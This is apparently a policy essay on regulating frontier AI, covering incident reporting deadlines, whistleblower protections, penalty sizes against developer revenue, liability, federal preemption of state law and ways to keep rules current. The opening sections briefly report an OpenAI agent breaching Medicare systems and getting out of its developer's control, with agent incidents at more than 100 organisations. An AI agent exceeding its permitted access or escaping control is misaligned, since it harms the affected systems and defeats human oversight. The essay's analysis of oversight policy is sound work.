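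Deadlines that start at discovery also reward a company for not looking for breaches. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the breach, longer than it took to report it. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have found out if OpenAI hadn't said anything. By October the company had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and it was using around 7,000 specialised chips to search its records for more. Rules could require developers to search the logs of any agent with internet access within, say, a week of each run. That would cost money, but a developer that can't afford these searches probably shouldn't give its agents internet access.

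Companies will report incidents more readily if a report doesn't automatically lead to a fine. American pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, and their reports have given safety researchers many near misses to study. A similar rule for AI could reduce fines for companies that report incidents promptly and increase them for companies that hide them, but it should not protect a company that had been reckless.

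Albanese's government is considering compulsory reporting, and OpenAI said it would welcome it. In Washington, the Super Intelligence Force is reviewing how the government receives reports of AI breaches. LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026) says the Force's recommendations will concern "existing authorities", so they may not include a new duty to report.

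### What an employee could have done

Somebody at OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach at least four weeks before Australia did. SB 53 protects some employees who speak up, but it might not have protected someone who reported this breach. It covers staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must reasonably believe either that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The act protects reports to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, or a suitable person inside the company, but not to the Australian government. California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of suspected crimes to public bodies, might have helped more.

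SB 53 also requires large developers to provide a channel for anonymous internal reports and to keep anyone who uses it informed about the investigation. In the EU, a 2019 directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, and the AI Office has a secure website for these reports.

The United States has no federal law specifically about AI whistleblowers. Jay Obernolte's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would prohibit retaliation against employees who report AI violations or security flaws, and let them take complaints to the Labor Department and then to court. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill has been in a House committee since May 2025 and that the committee has not yet met to amend it and vote on it. Anthropic's draft bill would also protect whistleblowers, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Congress could pass whistleblower protections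 on their own, because they require no new agency and no agreement on how to test a model. An insider may be the only person who can tell a regulator that a developer skipped its tests.

### How large the penalties are

The penalties in these laws look small next to the revenue of the companies that would pay them. Unconfirmed press reports in September 2026 put OpenAI's revenue at about $70 billion a year, or $192 million a day. The table compares the penalties with that figure.

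| Penalty | Maximum | Time the company takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | 23 minutes |
| Kill Switch Act, ordinary violation | $2 million a day | 15 minutes of each day |
| Kill Switch Act, defying an emergency order | $20 million a day | 2.5 hours of each day |
| EU AI Act | 3 percent of turnover, or $2.1 billion | 11 days |

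The Kill Switch Act's highest penalty is therefore about 10 percent of daily revenue, and a company would have to defy an order for 105 days before it owed as much as the largest EU fine. (The real EU fine would be smaller for a company growing this fast, because the Commission calculates it from the previous year's turnover.)

In the two-company game, a penalty deterred cheating only if its size multiplied by the chance of discovery exceeded the company's gain. Suppose a developer earns an extra $300 million by skipping tests and releasing a month early, with a one-in-four chance of being caught. The penalty would have to exceed $1.2 billion. The EU's maximum is high enough, but California would have to prove 1,200 violations to reach that amount. A company also risks lawsuits and damage to its reputation, so even a small fine may hurt if a court has publicly found that it lied about its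 tests.

Under the Kill Switch Act, a company could save money by ignoring a shutdown order. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to slow down or shut down a system after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. If the order covered everything the company sold, obeying it would cost $192 million a day in revenue, and defying it would cost $20 million. Defiance could still be cheaper after counting the expense of running the models. Few executives would openly defy an order during an emergency, and a court could jail them for contempt if a judge had confirmed it. Still, it would be better to tie the penalty to what the system earns while the company keeps it running.

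Anthropic's draft bill would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal court in Washington to halt a model, and no other agency could suspend one, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. This would protect developers from another letter like the one in June. But a judge with no technical staff would have to weigh disputed test results while the danger continued. Congress could instead let an agency act at once and make its order lapse after a week unless a judge extended it. The agency could then stop an attack in progress, and the company could soon respond to the evidence, which Anthropic couldn't do in June.

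### Liability

Fines go to the government, while lawsuits can compensate the people who were hurt. Victims can already sue AI companies for negligence or over a defective product. Legislators must decide whether to make those suits easier or to protect companies that have passed an audit.

California considered giving developers of certified AI models legal protection, then backed away from it. The March 2025 version of SB 813 would have given developers civil immunity for harm from a model that an approved private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). Another version replaced immunity with a presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. A victim could have overcome the presumption with evidence, but would have needed to know a good deal about what happened inside the company. The digest of the final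 law mentions neither the immunity nor the presumption.

Dropping the immunity was wise. With auditors whom developers choose and pay, it would have let a company buy protection from lawsuits. A weaker version has some merit, since a developer that has done everything a competent auditor asked has a fair claim to have been careful, but a court can already take that into account without a special rule.

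OpenAI's blueprint for federal law accepts that developers should be liable for severe harms, with no blanket protection from liability. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks this liability is what would give the blueprint's other duties consequences, but OpenAI states it only as a principle. A statute would have to specify which harms count, whether a victim must prove the developer was careless, and how to divide responsibility between the developer and a criminal who misused the model.

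Liability works badly when the harm is very small or very large. The Medicare breach injured nobody, so there was hardly anything to sue for, although it showed that an agent could get out of OpenAI's control. In Shavell's case, the harm is too large for the company to pay for. Its shareholders can't lose more than they invested, and Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that insurance and compensation funds couldn't cover the rest after a catastrophe.

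Nuclear law deals with part of this gap. Every American reactor operator must carry about $500 million of insurance, and if an accident costs more than that, all the operators contribute to a shared fund of more than $16 billion. Each operator therefore has a reason to care how safely the others run their plants. A similar fund would give AI developers the same reason to care about one another's safety, and might make them better at watching one another than a FINRA for AI would. Such a fund would not come close to paying for the damage from an epidemic, so a duty to prevent one still has to come first.

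### A federal floor or a ceiling

If Congress passes a frontier AI law, it has to decide what happens to state laws. Federal law can set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. For example, if Congress gave developers 15 days to report an incident, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline under a floor, but under a ceiling developers there would have the full 15 days.

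The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, mostly limited how far states could regulate AI developers, barring them from imposing "new substantive obligations" in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Under the revision Lori Trahan summarized in November, the Act would instead set a federal minimum and displace only weaker state laws. It would also require more incident reports, and audits of AI systems that help build their successors. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican co-author.

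Supporters of a federal ceiling want to spare developers fifty sets of audits and definitions. Their concern is legitimate, because a model is the same product in every state, and a safety team that has to reformat one report for several states has less time to improve the model. Catastrophic risks also cross state borders, so Congress is the natural body to deal with them.

The difficulty is that states would give up some of their own authority in exchange. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework anyone had yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it displaced so much state law (Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*). Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". Its own draft would override some state laws while letting the government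 act only against the most extreme dangers, and its critics dispute whether that counts as a strong federal law.

Ted Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership in January, accepts that federal rules may displace state ones once Congress has set a reasonable standard, but he would reject a ceiling that barred states from setting stricter rules. Democrats won both chambers in November, so the next Congress is more likely to choose a floor, which states could exceed. A bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

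Congress could also define what counts as an incident and write one reporting form for the whole country, then let state attorneys general enforce the federal rule, as they already can under the federal law on children's online privacy. Developers would have one set of duties. If a future president cut CAISI's budget or told it to stop bringing cases, California could still take a developer to court.

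## How the rules would be changed as AI changes

Parts of any law on frontier AI will go out of date. A computing threshold may no longer identify the dangerous models, or developers may encounter a danger that nobody foresaw when the law passed. Opponents of early regulation see this as a reason to wait, while most supporters see it as a reason to make the law easy to revise, which has its own drawbacks.

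### The pace objection

Legislators who act before they know how a technology fails may require the wrong remedy, which may outlast the problem. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives the example of the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Congress made manufacturers of digital audio recorders limit copying and pay royalties, but people then began copying music on personal computers instead. Congress has never repealed the act, though a federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that it did not cover an early MP3 player.

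The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research group that generally favours light regulation, calls such mistakes targeting errors. A rule can be both too broad and too narrow, prohibiting useful activity while missing the harm. In comments to the White House science office, ICLE recommended enforcing existing laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety while evidence about AI accumulates. Waiting lets a government regulate later with better information, whereas the damage from regulating early may be irreversible. Companies learn that a product is bad when customers abandon it, but agencies get no comparable signal when a rule fails.

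Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, made a similar argument in a July interview, *Steven Sinofsky* (Sinofsky, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026). He thinks governments are rushing to regulate AI before they understand it, and that existing laws may already deal with many of the risks. A commentary in Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, goes further, arguing that policymakers are far more likely to err by acting rashly than by waiting too long, and that their mistakes become obstacles that remain after the technology has changed.

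Most of the SAFE AI Act's duties would start 18 months after it passed, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest weakness. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic said in June 2026 that the length of task AI systems can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need, was doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, it would double 4.5 times in 18 months, an increase of about 23 times. If AI systems could complete eight-hour tasks when the act passed, they could complete tasks of about 180 hours, more than a month of full-time work, when the duties began.

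That figure is an extrapolation that depends heavily on the doubling time. If the doubling time is seven months, as METR measured for 2019 to 2025, the factor is only about 6. METR also considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and a model that can work for longer is not necessarily proportionally more dangerous. But even with a factor of 6, some of the tests Congress had in mind would probably be useless. The AI Kill Switch Act would require its rules within 90 days, according to Broadband Breakfast. At Anthropic's pace, tasks would get about 1.7 times longer in that time.

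These numbers are also a reason not to wait until regulators understand the technology. If models change this fast, the ones regulators have studied will be out of date by then.

History supports the objection less than its advocates suggest. The Los Angeles Times column points out that doctors identified black lung in coal miners in the mid-nineteenth century, but the federal government did not begin overseeing coal dust until 1969. The columnist picked cases in which the harm proved real, just as critics of regulation pick laws that proved useless. Still, allowing more than a century of preventable lung disease was a much worse mistake than putting a pointless copying limit on tape recorders.

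The advice to wait also needs an end point. In May 2023, when no AI agent had broken into anyone's systems, *Regulating AI* (Sinofsky, 2023) was already asking whether it was too soon to act. Birchtree's *It's always too soon…or too late* quotes a reply from that year by the blogger Nick Heer, who observed that rules get harder to create once an industry's companies are giants, so an industry that is too young to regulate may soon be too powerful to regulate.

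ICLE does offer a model for delaying regulation until a set date, the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004. The act let companies fly paying passengers who had been warned of the danger in writing, and barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from regulating passenger safety unless there was a serious incident. ICLE credits this with helping a new industry grow. But Congress originally set the ban to end in 2012, later moved the date to 2023, and has now extended it to 2028, so a decision to wait can be as hard to reverse as a decision to regulate.

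The space law also treated passengers and bystanders differently. The FAA kept its power to license launches and protect the general public, because people on the ground had not agreed to any risk. The same approach to AI would mean waiting to regulate products that might disappoint their own users, but making early rules for models that might help start an epidemic. ICLE's example therefore supports licensing for the gravest dangers better than it supports delaying regulation of all AI.

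### Ways to keep a rule current

People in this debate differ over who should change the rules, but everyone seems to agree that Congress should not fix every detail permanently. Rep. Sara Jacobs's office describes the SAFE AI Act as "built to adapt as the technology changes". Andrew Freedman of Fathom said in the statement published by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work".

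**Leaving the detail to an agency.** Congress can enact a broad duty, such as testing frontier models for dangerous abilities, and let an agency define "frontier model" and choose the tests. Winter and Bullock show the advantage of this with SB 1047, the bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. If an agency had set the threshold, it could have changed it without waiting for legislators to pass a new bill.

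An earlier draft of SB 1047 left the definition to a regulator. Winter and Bullock think legislators probably added the cost threshold to reassure start-ups, who could rely on a number that officials could not lower. Agencies also answer to voters less directly than legislators do, and the Supreme Court has recently limited how much Congress may delegate to them. Agencies can be slow too. The Commerce Department took six years to settle its rule on hacking tools. But agencies seem better than legislatures at removing restrictions that no longer work. Officials relaxed the gene-splicing guidelines and the encryption limits without waiting for Congress, while the tape-recorder law is still in force.

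Winter and Bullock also suggest **conditional rules**, which take effect only when a specified event occurs. For example, a statute could require stronger protection of model weights once any model passes a published test of hacking ability. Developers would know in advance what the rule will require of them, because its text stays the same as AI changes. The drawback is that people have to agree on the test, and there is no agreed limit yet for hacking or biology.

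**Scheduled review.** SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update definitions such as "frontier model", but the legislature has to pass any change. The July version of the federal FRONTIER Act used the same threshold as California, 10^26 operations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better algorithms were halving the computing needed for a given ability every eight months. If that continues, a year later about 3.5 × 10^25 operations would produce a model as capable as the 10^26 threshold was meant to catch.

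The reviewers would also have to decide whether to raise or lower the threshold. They would need to lower it as algorithms improve if the aim is to keep covering the same level of danger, and raise it as developers train larger models if the aim is to cover only the few most capable ones. A statute should specify which aim the reviewers should follow, or each review will reopen the argument about whom the law should cover.

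**Temporary control-list entries.** The Commerce Department created category 0Y521, the temporary section that Mayer Brown suggested using for AI models, in 2012. An item normally stays there for a year. The department can renew the listing twice if the United States has proposed that other countries adopt the control too, and after that only if a senior official finds that national security or foreign policy requires it. In January 2020 the department used the category for software that trains neural networks to recognise objects in satellite images. Exporters had no chance to comment before the control took effect. But they could read exactly which features it covered, and it applied to every company's software, which made it a big improvement on a private letter. The category covers only exports, so the department can't use it to make an American developer test a model or delay its release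 at home.

**Emergency orders that lapse.** An agency that finds an attack in progress can't wait for public comments before issuing an order. Making the order expire within days unless someone renews it limits the harm from a mistake. But an expiry date does little if the official who issued the order can renew it alone. National emergencies in the United States lapse after a year unless the president extends them, and presidents have extended the one that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 more than forty times. That is a good reason to leave renewal to a judge.

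A **sunset clause** ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. ICLE recommends such clauses for all future AI regulation. They prevent another tape-recorder law, but they also let opponents end a law simply because Congress fails to act, which happens often. Winter and Bullock note that only 27 of its bills became law in 2023. By Kaplow's reasoning about cost, a rule that expires early may also never justify the work of drafting it.

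A sunset clause seems more useful for the parts of a law that take power away from others. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the first version of the federal framework would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years. If federal regulation disappointed, the states would have regained their authority automatically. But if a safety duty expires because Congress misses the date for renewing it, the public loses its protection.

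### When a flexible rule stops being a rule

Fuller's requirements of publicity and stability give a way to compare these methods.

| Method | Can people read the new requirement before it applies? | How long can they rely on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Agency regulation | Usually, and they can comment on drafts | Until the agency revises it, which often takes years |
| Rule with a trigger | Yes | Indefinitely, although nobody knows the date of the trigger |
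| Scheduled review | Yes | At least until the next review |
| Code of practice | Yes, if the drafters publish it early enough | Until the next edition |
| Temporary control-list entry | Only from the day it applies | One year, often more |
| Emergency order | No | Days or weeks |
| Sunset clause | Yes | Until the end date |

Frequent change does less damage than unpredictable or hidden change. A developer can plan around a threshold that falls every January by a published formula, as taxpayers do with tax brackets that move with inflation. In the federal review of new models, officials reportedly keep the threshold secret, so developers can't plan around it. The Next Web's *the US is regulating AI with rules nobody can read* (2026) quotes Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, on Washington's approach last summer: "Without rules, businesses can't plan."

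H.L.A. Hart pointed out that a legal system needs "rules of change" as well as rules of conduct. An AI statute could name the official responsible for changing its details, require a published draft and reasons, and set a minimum notice period of perhaps 60 days, with emergency orders as the only exception. Officials could avoid the notice period by using emergency orders for ordinary business, so the statute should also limit how many times they may issue the same order.

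### What happened in Europe

The EU has already tried several of these methods. The European Commission's original AI Act proposal of 2021 barely covered general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared while legislators were still negotiating, and the EU "scrambled to modify" the text, as CSIS puts it. The final act dealt with uncertainty partly by delegating power to the Commission, which can change the threshold of 10^25 operations unless the European Parliament or the member states object. But the Commission can't change the decision to regulate models instead of companies. Winter and Bullock observe that regulating models has already caused confusion about when a modified model counts as a new one.

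The act called for a code of practice to set out the detailed duties. The Commission's AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting, and nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities, governments and campaign groups took part. They started in September 2024 and published three drafts before the final version. The act required a finished code by 2 May 2025, but it appeared on 10 July, just over three weeks before the duties began.

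Drafting the code took a little over nine months, compared with more than three years for the act itself, and produced far more detail about testing than legislators could have managed. But the experts who drafted it were unelected, and campaign groups criticised the separate workshops that developers got with them. Companies could also refuse to sign, as Meta did, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both must still obey the act and show in some other way that they comply, so the code has more force than a voluntary commitment.

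The act's separate duties for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but they depended on technical standards that Europe's standards bodies had failed to finish on time. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a postponement as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The National Law Review reported that the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. The package moved the duties to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. It also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

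For eight months, companies didn't know which date to prepare for. Those that gambled on a delay were right, and avoided spending money as early as those that prepared on time. This will make the next European deadline less credible. A better statute would start each duty a fixed period after the relevant technical standard appeared, with a final date in case it never did. The Commission had proposed something close to this, but legislators chose fixed dates.

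The Omnibus is also evidence against the claim that early rules are nearly impossible to undo. European legislators took eight months to change a major law once they decided it wasn't ready. It is much less certain that they would have tightened the law as quickly, since delay suited the companies concerned.

### Radical optionality and regulatory debt

Winter and Bullock's own answer to the pace problem, published in April 2026, is "radical optionality". They argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost without limit on becoming able to regulate well later. Their reasoning is that transformative AI might arrive within ten years, and nobody knows what it will be able to do. A government that waited until the danger was obvious would then need years to hire experts and build secure ways of handling information. They would fund a measure even if it had a 95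 percent chance of being wasted, because it could still affect the most important invention in history.

Their list includes reports to government on frontier models, independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, and a larger CAISI with its authority set in statute. They also want a reserve corps of private-sector experts whom officials could call on in an emergency. They expect the burden on companies to be small. For example, a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed would have amounted to about five companies each sending one email every few months.

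They deliberately left out broader emergency powers. Research on the concentration of power had largely convinced them that a government could use control over AI to entrench itself or punish its opponents, and they thought the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic illustrated the problem. That fear is reasonable, but the omission leaves a gap in the plan. If CAISI found a model too dangerous to release, it would know a great deal about the model but couldn't stop the release without Congress or another improvised use of export law. The plan also doesn't define what evidence would end the waiting period. By July, after the export-control letter, Bullock was urging Congress to pass a federal framework, provided it displaced less state law.

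Ramzanali and Lenhart worry more about small laws than large ones. Programmers use "technical debt" for shortcuts that get software out on time but make every later change harder. Regulatory debt similarly builds up when a government relies on laws written for other purposes and industries instead of passing suitable ones. The June export controls are a clear example, but Ramzanali and Lenhart also include the state transparency laws and Anthropic's draft bill, because each assumes that a capable public regulator already exists.

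Ramzanali and Lenhart's main historical example is privacy. In 1973 a federal advisory committee proposed general principles for handling personal data, including a right for people to see and correct their own records. Congress applied them only to federal agencies. It then passed narrow laws as problems came up, such as a 1988 law on video rentals after a reporter obtained a Supreme Court nominee's rental history. The United States still has no general privacy law. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to stop legislating one problem at a time and create one expert agency with power over safety testing, competition and data protection.

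Winter and Bullock, like Ramzanali and Lenhart, want a government with far more expertise and believe that early choices are hard to reverse, but the two pairs disagree about which early choices to fear. Winter and Bullock would pass light reporting laws now and leave other rules open, while Ramzanali and Lenhart expect that no stronger laws would follow. A new agency could satisfy both pairs if Congress gave it staff and information first and actually granted it stronger powers later.

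The evidence so far is mixed. California passed SB 53 in 2025 and two laws on auditors a year later, so a light law there did lead to more. Congress has a worse record, as the history of privacy legislation suggests. It can write AI bills quickly. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the FRONTIER Act went from discussion draft to introduced bill in seven weeks. But more than four months later, neither chamber had passed it.

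Winter and Bullock would look right if the first years of incident reports showed that today's bills had addressed the wrong dangers, and if Congress then acted on what it had learned. The case for Ramzanali and Lenhart's view would be stronger if companies cited a thin federal law as a reason to pass nothing more, or if officials again responded to a dangerous model with a statute written for another purpose. Congress could reduce that last risk now by including a narrow power to block a model in the same law that pays for the experts.
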